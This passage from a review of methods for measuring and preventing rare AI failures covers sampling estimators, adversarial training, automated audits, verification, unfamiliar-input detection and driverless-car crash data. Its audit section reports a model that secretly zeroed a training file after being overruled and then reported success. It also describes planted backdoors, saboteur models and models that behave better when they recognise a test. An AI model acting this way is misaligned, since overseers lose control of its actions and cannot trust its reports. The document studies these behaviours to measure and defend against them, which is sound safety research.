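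But accuracy depends heavily on the grouping. In one test, a small model continued a children's story, and a failure was a toxic continuation, which had a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. The method was about twice as efficient as direct sampling when the groups were based on the model's activations early in the story and on a toxicity score later. Using the toxicity score throughout made it less efficient than direct sampling, probably because the opening words of a story rarely show how it will end. With random groups, 91% of runs found no toxic story.

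Even with the better grouping, estimates from single runs typically varied by more than the probability itself. The average of 40 runs was within about 4% of the reference value, but agreement that close was partly luck, given how much the runs varied.

Splitting has an advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after collecting their samples, so more stories counted as failures. Reusing samples from a steered model gave an estimate 58% too low at the lowest threshold, because steering had concentrated the samples on the original kind of failure. Estimates from the splitting samples were off by at most about 14%.

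Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to activations instead of text. They start with activations typical of ordinary inputs and move copies of them in small random steps towards values that would produce the target token. This reduces the problem of zero estimates, but the estimate will be wrong if the method's fitted description of which activations are plausible is wrong.

A related approach repeatedly rewrites one text. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) used it to study how often a model trained on simple children's stories writes something very hard to read. At each step, the software cuts the story at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours difficult text. Reweighting then recovers the model's original probabilities. Small edits may never reach an isolated kind of failure.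 In tests by Yang and colleagues, the approach found no events rarer than about 10⁻⁵.

### Access, cost and typical errors

The table compares the main methods. It lists the rates at which researchers have checked each method against direct counts, so these rates are not hard limits.

| Method | Access needed | Cost in the tests | Rates tested | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Outputs only | About 100/*p* samples for a 10% error | Any, given enough samples | Finds no failures |
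| Steered model (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights and examples of the behaviour | 500 to 1,000 samples per prompt, after choosing settings | Around 10⁻⁴ | Misses some forms of failure |
| Retrained copy (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights and a training signal | Training, then as few as 128 samples | Down to 10⁻⁹ | Neglects forms that the signal does not favour |
| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Token probabilities before and after fine-tuning | About 1,000 labelled samples and an unlabelled scan | Down to about 10⁻⁵ | The trend bends |
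| Splitting of text (Liu and colleagues) | Activations and a score for unfinished text | About 14,000 samples in the story test | Around 10⁻⁵ | Cannot tell which replies are promising |
| Activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) | Activations and a formal input distribution | About 65,000 runs | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ | Treats dependent parts as independent |

Outsiders who can only send prompts to a commercial model are mostly limited to direct sampling. The developer has the weights and usually the earlier checkpoints, and so could use any of these methods. The lowest rates in the table come from small models and simple events, such as the output of a single token. Nobody has verified an estimate near 10⁻⁹ for a complex behaviour in a leading model, partly because a direct check would take billions of samples.

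### The failure and the prompts must be known

All these methods require someone to define the failure beforehand in a form that software can check, and the check has to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 10,000, the measured failure rate will be about 10⁻⁴ even if the model never fails. Something similar happened in one of the coding tasks that Reichherzer and colleagues used, where the test was meant to detect a security flaw. For two of the fine-tuned models, every failure in the direct count came from a program that loaded data safely but had a different defect, because it did not handle an error as the test required.

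The tester must also know the prompts. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request without changing its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording gives little information about another. Conversations are even harder to test because the tester must also model how a user would respond to each reply.

Sampling methods for rare outputs could measure how often random variation makes a driverless car misjudge a junction that engineers have already simulated. If no simulation contains a flood, these methods would not reveal that the car drives into floodwater.

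ARC has suggested covering unforeseen situations with an input distribution broad enough to give some probability to any situation that might arise in use. But a very broad distribution makes each situation extremely rare. Choosing 20 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 can produce any 20-token prompt, but each prompt has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. A distribution concentrated on realistic prompts would make failures easier to measure, but its designer would have to decide which situations are realistic.

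## Searching for failures and training against them

Sampling measures how often a system fails when situations arise with their usual frequencies. In a search for failures, the tester can choose any input, however unlikely, and stop at the first one that makes the system fail. One such input shows that a failure exists, but not how often users will encounter it.

### Learning from weaker agents

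Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, searched for failures in two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks, and any collision with a wall was a failure. In the other, the agent had to keep a humanoid body from falling over. A typical fully trained humanoid agent fell in one episode in 110,000. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the agent was trained on.

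The researchers trained a second network to predict the risk of failure from the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the body's initial pose. The final agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they trained this network on records from earlier in training, when failures were common. They drew many starting conditions at random, ran the final agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. This typically took 5 episodes instead of 1,000 in the driving task, and 33 instead of 110,000 in the humanoid task.

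The predictor can badly overestimate how often the final agent fails and still be useful, because the search only uses it to rank starting conditions. If the final agent is 10,000 times as reliable as an early one from every pose, the riskiest pose stays the same. The method breaks down if the final agent fails in ways the earlier ones did not. Rerunning the agent from conditions that had caused failures in training was a less dependable way to find failures. One humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those conditions but could still fall from others.

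Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor for importance sampling. Estimating the humanoid agent's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. The reduction is only 34-fold because an estimate has to cover every important kind of failure, while a search needs to find only one failure. All the starting conditions came from the training distribution, so these experiments tested rare situations but not new ones.

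### Adding failures to the training data

In *adversarial training*, developers search for inputs on which the model fails, add them to the training data with the right answers, retrain the model and search again. This gives rare situations more weight in the average loss. For example, 1,000 variants of a one-in-a-million situation would make up 1% of a training set of 100,000 examples.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to eliminate one kind of failure this way. Their system, built at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, continued short stories, and it failed if it wrote that a character was injured. One language model proposed sentences, and a second model, the classifier, blocked those that seemed to involve an injury. Contractors wrote examples that involved injuries but got past the classifier, first by hand and later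 with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. GPT-3 paraphrased some of the handwritten examples to produce more. By the end, adversarial examples made up about 11% of the training data.

The average time contractors took to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. On ordinary stories, however, every version of the classifier, including the one with no adversarial training, missed two or three of 2,447 injuries. These counts are too small to reveal even a halving of the failure rate. Much of the system's reliability came from a very strict threshold. The classifier blocked any sentence to which it assigned more than about a 0.2% chance of involving an injury, and so rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones.

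Later that year Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), called the project's original announcement "too positive" in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random samples, and a colleague had needed only about 40 minutes to find a sentence that described a gruesome death but got past the final classifier. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline cases, so the classifier had seen few blatant ones in training. It may also have learned to recognise the style of the contractors' rewrites, in which case the longer search times are mainly evidence of resistance to that style of attack.

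The post does not treat the project as evidence that adversarial training can't work, because the models were small and the researchers updated them too rarely. It also attributes the misses to a lack of competence, since a classifier that misunderstands a sentence can't tell that someone was hurt. A larger model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but that would be weak evidence about whether adversarial training can correct a model that has the wrong aim.

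### Perturbing internal activations

Adversarial training needs inputs that cause the failure, and sometimes nobody can construct one. For example, a backdoor might respond only to one obscure phrase. *Latent adversarial training* avoids this problem by changing the model's activations directly. Write *f* for the model's earlier layers and *g* for its later ones, so that the output for input *x* is *g*(*f*(*x*)). For each training example, an algorithm finds the small change δ to the activations that most increases the loss *L*, and training then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss despite that change:

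minimise the sum over examples of max *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *y*), where the size of δ is at most ε

Here *y* is the right output. Ordinary adversarial training often uses the same formula with δ added to *x* instead.

Suppose the obscure phrase shifts the activations in a certain direction, and the later layers respond to that shift with harmful behaviour. The algorithm can find the direction without being given the phrase, and training can then weaken the response. The algorithm may miss the backdoor if the phrase shifts the activations by more than ε. It may also waste compute on activations that no real input can produce.

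Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, planted backdoors in several models and tried to remove them without using the triggers. They scored each method on how well it combined ordinary accuracy with robustness. In an image classifier, perturbing activations improved this score by 68% more than perturbing inputs when the trigger was a patch added to the image, but by only 1.5% more when the trigger was a natural feature of the photograph. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, perturbing activations removed backdoors better with one training dataset, but perturbing inputs removed the same backdoors better with another.

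Some settings of both methods made the language model's backdoors stronger, much as clean data did in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. The results also depended heavily on which layer the researchers perturbed.

If developers know roughly which behaviour they fear, they can search for perturbations to a model's activations that produce it, then train the model against them. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, found that this made fine-tuning better at removing backdoors with unknown triggers. They also tested six kinds of attack on the safeguards of Llama-3-8B. The most successful attack worked 14% of the time after ordinary refusal training and 7% of the time when training also included perturbations. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that gaps remain partly because such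 perturbations explore only straight-line directions close to familiar activations, while real attacks probably change activations in more complicated ways.

### Automated audits of language models

To test a model that holds conversations and uses tools, a researcher has to invent whole situations. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses other language models to do much of this work. The researcher writes a short scenario description, called a seed. An auditor model then plays the user, simulates the tools' results, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model scores the transcript from 0 to 1 on traits such as deceiving the user, cooperating with misuse, and taking drastic steps that nobody requested.

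Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181 seeds. Running each seed with two auditor models produced 362 transcripts for each model tested. Researchers base seeds on real incidents, other safety research and brainstorming, and sometimes try them first on older models, which misbehave more readily. Uesato and colleagues used weaker agents for the same reason. The scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on how many seeds could plausibly draw out each behaviour.

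In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri and found models that secretly altered code, helped to conceal fraud, mislabelled data and coached people to disclose confidential information. In one scenario, set in a fictional AI lab, the model learned from its files that the project lead had overruled its objection to a training run. In one transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a key input file with zeros, let the run finish and reported success. It interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs of the scenario and openly in 8 more. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and ten other models never did in 20 runs each.

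With zero cases in 20 runs, the true rate in that scenario could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The researchers had also refined the scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that they did not find the version most likely to make that model misbehave.

Audits can also miss failures because a model recognises the test and behaves better than it would in use. Anthropic rewrote unrealistic seeds and added a filter for implausible auditor messages, which together cut signs of such recognition by a median of 47% in Claude models. But the more realistic scenarios often placed the opportunity for misconduct later, among mundane details, and some models never noticed it. This may partly explain why those models scored better on unrequested actions.

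Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. In comparisons with transcripts of real use, audits then passed as the real transcript 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. A rate of 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. The rate at which models cheated on coding tasks did not change significantly, so the earlier lack of realism had probably not hidden much cheating.

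Some failures have appeared only in use. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, a forum commentary, discusses an OpenAI model that disobeyed an instruction while working on a long task, a failure that existing evaluations had missed. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that testing before release will always miss some problems, and describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to detect such problems from users' reactions.

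### Calibrating a search on planted failures

Finding a failure proves that it exists, at least under the conditions of the test, but a search that finds nothing may have missed failures that are there. To judge how reliable a clean result is, researchers can plant failures in some models and count how many the search detects.

Suppose a search detects a share *s* of failures of a certain kind and raises no false alarms. If the probability that a model has such a failure was π before the search, then after a clean result it is

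π(1 − *s*) / (1 − π*s*)

If the prior probability of a failure (π) is 20%, a search that finds nothing lowers it to 2.4% when the search's detection rate (*s*) is 90%, but only to 18% when *s* is 10%. A search with a known detection rate therefore supports a much stronger conclusion than an untested one.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's auditing process. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two benign ones. However, three successes out of three are compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a clean audit would only lower the probability that a model is a saboteur from 20% to 14%. The researchers also had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

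Detection rates vary with the kind of failure and how it got into the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that one agent found seven of ten planted quirks but struggled with subtle ones, such as self-promotion. *AuditBench* (2026) describes 56 models with hidden behaviours. Auditors had more success when a model had learned its behaviour from documents than from demonstrations. Stronger training against confessing also made the behaviours harder to find.

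A search calibrated on planted failures supports strong conclusions only about failures that resemble them. It helps if one team plants the failures and another searches without knowing what they are, but the first team can plant only failures it can imagine and knows how to train into a model. Failures that arise in ordinary training may be harder or easier to find, and we can't tell which from the detection rate for planted ones.

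### Proving that a region contains no failures

*Formal verification* aims to prove that no input in a stated region causes a stated failure. For example, a tiny network might output max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1), with any output above 1.5 counted as a failure. For *x* between 0 and 2, the first term is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, so the output is at most 2. This limit is too loose to rule out a failure, but splitting the region at *x* = 1 gives a tighter one. From 0 to 1 the output equals *x*, and from 1 to 2 it equals *x* − (*x* − 1), which is 1. The output therefore never exceeds 1, which rules out a failure in this region.

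A network with *n* units that can each be active or inactive has up to 2*ⁿ* combinations of active and inactive units, too many to check one by one. Verification tools calculate limits for large parts of the input region at once and split only the parts where the limits are too loose.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on an annual contest between these tools. Each problem specifies a network, a region of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. A tool can return a proof, a counterexample or no answer, so running out of time does not count as evidence of safety. The report still calls neural network verification an open problem.

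The benchmarks include networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. These have only five inputs and 300 hidden units, so the region can cover a wide range of distances, angles and speeds. Another benchmark is based on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Leading language models are far larger, and their parameters alone would not fit in the 24 GB of memory on the largest graphics processor available in the contest.

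With images, the region often consists of slightly altered versions of a single picture. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, allowing each pixel to change by up to 1% of the brightness range covers at most about one part in 10¹³³² of all possible images. Most images outside the region are meaningless noise, but some show the same digit in someone else's handwriting.

Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the specification's limits, so two tools could in principle both receive credit for opposite answers. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the stated region, but rounding can still affect borderline outputs.

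Writing a specification can be harder than proving that a network meets it. The contest's original specification language could not express properties that involve several networks, but a version released in 2026 can. Still, nobody has a formula that defines "a flooded road" in terms of pixel values, or "a character was injured" in terms of words. Developers could use a second network to generate pictures of floods from settings such as water depth and lighting, and try to prove that the car stops for every setting. The proof would cover every picture the second network can generate, but not a real flood that looks different from all of them.

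## Recognising unfamiliar inputs and declining to act

No search or proof can cover every situation a system might meet. But a car that can't handle a flooded road could still avoid harm if its software recognised the scene as unfamiliar and stopped the car, asked for help or handed control to a person. A detector of unfamiliar inputs usually computes a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but raises more false alarms.

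### Signals of unfamiliarity

A classifier assigns each class a probability, and the simplest sign that an input may be unfamiliar is that the highest probability is low, for example no more than 40%. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this signal measures how unsure the model is about which known class to choose, rather than whether the input is unfamiliar. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs. An ordinary photograph that contains two known objects may get a low top probability, even though the training data included many like it. In tests of 14 image classifiers, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, signals of this kind also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

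Another signal that an input is unfamiliar is the distance between its activations in a late layer of the network and those of the training examples. This works only if the network has learned features that distinguish the unfamiliar input, and training does not specifically encourage it to learn them. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance signal ranked a dog as less familiar than a known object only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *CORE* (2026) found that the performance of distance signals also depends more on the network's design than the performance of signals based on class scores does.

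Developers can also measure how much models trained from different random seeds disagree. This signal misses mistakes that all the models share, as when all five models trained on data without strong storms underestimated Hurricane Lee. More training data can worsen this problem by making the models agree more, even about inputs unlike any in the data.

Adding an "anything else" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Training a network to be unsure about a large set of unfamiliar images improved detection of unfamiliar inputs in most tests, but it lowered accuracy on distorted versions of familiar objects by more than 10%.

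### Why a generative model can prefer unfamiliar images

A generative model learns the distribution of its training inputs, so it can estimate how likely a new input is under that distribution. This estimate can be higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, even though it seems the most direct signal of unfamiliarity. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model rated pictures of house numbers as more likely than new CIFAR-10 photographs. Two other kinds of generative model did the same, and averaging five models did not help.

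A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose each image is a random point with 3,072 coordinates, one for each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image, and each coordinate independently follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The squared distance of these points from the centre averages 3,072, and the log of the probability density falls by half the squared distance. Points from another source with the same mean but a variance of 0.8 have an average squared distance of about 2,458. Their log density is therefore typically about 307 higher, which makes their density under the model about 10¹³³ times as high. Yet almost no training points lie so close to the centre, because their squared distances rarely differ from 3,072 by more than about 200.

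Real images are more complicated, but Nalisnick and colleagues found that the house numbers had roughly the same average colour values as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance. Making images greyer reduced their variance and raised their likelihood. In a later paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), they proposed checking whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, so that an input can be flagged if its likelihood is too high or too low. This method detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases.

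### Confidence after a shift

A detector based on confidence is easier to use if the confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are right. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether calibration holds under distribution shift. They distorted test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, for the median distorted test set and for the one at the upper quartile, which had a larger gap than three quarters of the others.

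| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Single network, recalibrated | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Accuracy and calibration got worse with every method as the distortion increased. Recalibration, which rescales a network's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out examples from the training distribution, worked well for small shifts but much less well for large ones. On a dataset of online advertisements, it made the predicted probabilities worse after a shift. Ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained networks, performed best in most of the tests. An ensemble of five gave most of the benefit, but needs about five times as much computing as one network.

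Ensembles still failed on some realistic problems. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mixture that included 60 new classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right.

### No detector works for every kind of novelty

To calculate the probability that an input is unfamiliar, one needs to know how likely it would be if it came from outside the training distribution, and the training data do not contain this information. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) formalise this problem in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. They call detection learnable if some algorithm approaches the best available detector as the training data grow, whatever the unfamiliar data are. They prove that no algorithm can do this if the unfamiliar data may be anything.

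The trouble comes from overlap. Suppose a camera image of water on a road could show either a familiar puddle or an unfamiliar flood. Whether the car should treat the image as unfamiliar depends on how often each occurs in use. Training data that contain only puddles are the same whether floods are common or rare, so no algorithm can learn the right choice from them. (The Ben-David bound has a similar gap, since its last term depends on right answers in deployment.)

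Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible to learn even when they never overlap with familiar ones. Fang and colleagues prove that, in this case, ordinary fully connected networks can learn to do it only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They also identify more favourable conditions, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from the training images in both content and style. They conclude that different situations need different detectors.

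Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, in which the amount of data needed may vary from problem to problem. A developer relying on this definition may not know in advance how much data is enough.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a range or set that contains the right answer at a chosen rate. Suppose a model predicts how long a car will wait at a junction, and its developers want a range that contains the true wait 95% of the time. They run the model on 19 junctions not used in training and record each error. If the largest error is 4 seconds and the model predicts a wait of 10 seconds at the next junction, the range is 6 to 14 seconds.

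The guarantee holds if the 19 calibration junctions and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 20 cases is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, so the range has at least a 95% chance of containing the true wait. This is true even for a bad model, though the errors and the range will be large. With only 18 calibration cases, even a range set by the largest error would not guarantee 95%.

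If the model instead chooses between actions, the method returns the set of all actions that fit the input about as well as the right actions fitted the calibration cases. When the set contains more than one action, the car can ask for help.

The 95% guarantee is an average over all situations. If 2% of junctions are covered in snow, the range could be wrong at all of them and the guarantee would still hold. Exchangeability also fails under distribution shift, because a new case from a changed environment is more likely to have an extreme error.

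*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) shows how to restore the guarantee when developers know how the mix of inputs has changed. Each case gets a weight *w*, its probability in deployment divided by its probability in calibration. The chance of 1 in 20 for the new case then becomes

*w*(new) / [sum of the calibration weights + *w*(new)]

If this share is above 5%, the method cannot give a finite range. In the blackout example, a dead traffic light has a weight of 10,000 and a working one has a weight of about 0.9. With 19 working lights in the calibration set, a new dead light has a share of 99.8%. The method therefore returns an unlimited range, which is a useful warning. A finite range would require about 190,000 calibration junctions, of which roughly two would have dead lights.

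In practice, the weights are often unknown, and guaranteeing a low error rate can require a system to withhold most of its claims. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) applied a conformal filter to a vision-language model's claims about which objects appear in an image. To keep false claims below 5% of those it let through, the filter had to withhold more than 80% of all claims. When the system could gather more evidence by zooming in or cropping the image before deciding, the share of caption claims it could make with an error rate guaranteed to be under 10% rose from 24% to 34%.

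*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested rules for when a language model should decline to make a decision after a shift in the data. The rules were meant to keep errors below 10% of the decisions made, with at most a 10% chance of exceeding this limit. Errors averaged about 5% to 6%, but they exceeded the limit in 3 to 6 of 27 tests, more than the roughly 2.7 that a 10% chance allows. The models answered only 33% to 60% of cases.

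### Whether language models decline

A language model can decline to answer by saying that it doesn't know or by asking for a missing detail. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer, such as what dose to give a dog of unstated weight. Larger models were hardly better at declining. Two models trained to reason step by step declined 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. While reasoning, they sometimes expressed doubt but still gave a definite answer.

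Those models are now out of date, but newer ones have had a similar problem. For *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) made 702 pairs of simulated videos. One video in each pair showed the outcome, and in the other a wall hid it or the video ended too soon. They also asked unanswerable questions about the complete videos. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer in 30% of the unanswerable cases, and in 83% when instructed to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. With that instruction, it wrongly declined to answer in only 4.2% of the answerable cases.

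In an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, a simple classifier could often predict from the activations whether a case was answerable, even though the model's replies seldom reflected this. Shifting the activations along a particular direction made the model decline more or less often. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch between models' internal signals of accuracy and their stated confidence. Making the stated confidence follow the internal signal reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven.

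One reason models guess instead of declining may be how developers score them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that most tests give no credit for declining, so a guess can only help. If a wrong answer instead loses *L* points and a right one gains 1, guessing raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered factual questions after being told of equivalent scoring rules. All four scored below zero under each penalty, so they would have done better by declining every question.

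Models have since improved greatly on a test with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* first appeared in 2025, the best score was 4.8 out of 100 and only three models scored above zero. On the harder *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly. These figures imply that it answers about 12% wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. For Gemini 4 Carbon, this share was 4%. A low share is not enough by itself, because a model could reach zero by declining every question.

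A model may have been trained on many unanswerable questions, so questions about newly invented names are a closer test of how it handles unfamiliar inputs. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe and allowed them to answer "NA". Individual models classified between 0.5% and 92% of the invented species as if they were real.

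### Most alarms about rare inputs are false

Even an excellent detector can be hard to use when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of unfamiliar inputs, raises false alarms on 1% of familiar ones, and faces one unfamiliar input in 10,000. Among a million inputs:

| | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | 100 | 99 |
| Familiar inputs | 999,900 | 9,999 |

There are about 100 false alarms for each true one, so about 99% of alarms are false. For even half of them to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. The image detectors that Li and colleagues tested were far worse. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, signals based on confidence caught fewer than 40% of unfamiliar images. If one image in 10,000 were unfamiliar, that would mean more than 1,200 false alarms for each true one.

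Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce false alarms from 1% to 0.01% if their mistakes were independent. But both may react to the same harmless oddity, such as glare on the camera. Li and colleagues found that combining confidence with distance helped on some datasets but gave no clear advantage on others.

The ratio of true to false alarms rises when unfamiliar inputs become common. If they make up one input in ten, the same detector raises about 11 true alarms for each false one. A sudden rise in alarms can therefore be good evidence of a shift, even if each alarm on its own is weak evidence.

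### When stopping is unsafe

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. A chatbot that asks an unnecessary question wastes a few seconds, while a car that brakes for no reason on a motorway may cause a crash. Suppose stopping does 1 unit of harm and wrongly continuing does 20. Stopping is then better whenever the chance that continuing is wrong is above 5%. If stopping does 10 units of harm, because the car is on a railway crossing or in rising water, that chance has to be above 50%.

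Handing over control has drawbacks too. A person who has not been watching the road needs time to understand the situation, and remote operators may be overwhelmed if a blackout leaves a whole fleet needing help at once. Similarly, a software agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

To choose between these options, a system has to estimate the harm each would cause, and it may be unable to do so in a situation it does not recognise. Carrying out the choice can also be difficult. A car pulling over on a flooded road, for example, has to distinguish the verge from a ditch full of water.

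## The road record of driverless cars

Driverless taxis are the best-documented public case of a learned system meeting rare situations on a large scale. US operators must report crashes to NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, and Waymo also publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is several hundred human lifetimes of driving, so the fleet has probably met many once-in-a-lifetime situations hundreds of times.

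### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Crash counts for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare fairly because, until 2025, operators of driverless cars had to report almost any contact, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. To allow for this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the operators' accounts of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. They counted 64 crashes that met this standard for driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas and years, based on police records, was 4.06 per million miles. Both figures leave out freeways.

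Waymo's own comparison is more recent and covers five times the distance. It adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, and for injury crashes that people don't report. Waymo's researchers have published the method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

| Analysis | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
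|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Any that a person would report | 64 | 68% | 60% to 75% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Injury | 14 | 81% | 68% to 89% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Injury | about 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | about 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts and intervals for Waymo's analysis follow from its published percentages if we treat the human rate as exact. Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

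Some of the reduction in injuries comes from cars with nobody inside. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study, 31 were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crash reports from all US operators with a national sample of human crashes. A smaller share of the driverless crashes injured someone, and empty cars accounted for about 42% of that difference. But empty cars can't explain most of Waymo's advantage, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's rate of crashes that deploy an airbag is also 82% lower than the human rate.

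The evidence is much weaker for particular cities and types of crash. Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study was 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where it had only two crashes. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, so few that its true rate could be anywhere from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

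Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If *R* is the chance of completing one mile without a death, the chance of completing *n* miles without one is *Rⁿ*. Setting this to 5% gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln *R* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

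By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving before putting the cars into service. Waymo has since come close to 275 million miles, but mostly by running a taxi service, so the public was already using the cars while the evidence was being collected.

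For injuries, the same formula requires only about 4 million injury-free miles, because human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars have been in injury crashes, but far fewer than expected of human drivers over the same distance. Its mileage is therefore ample for this comparison.

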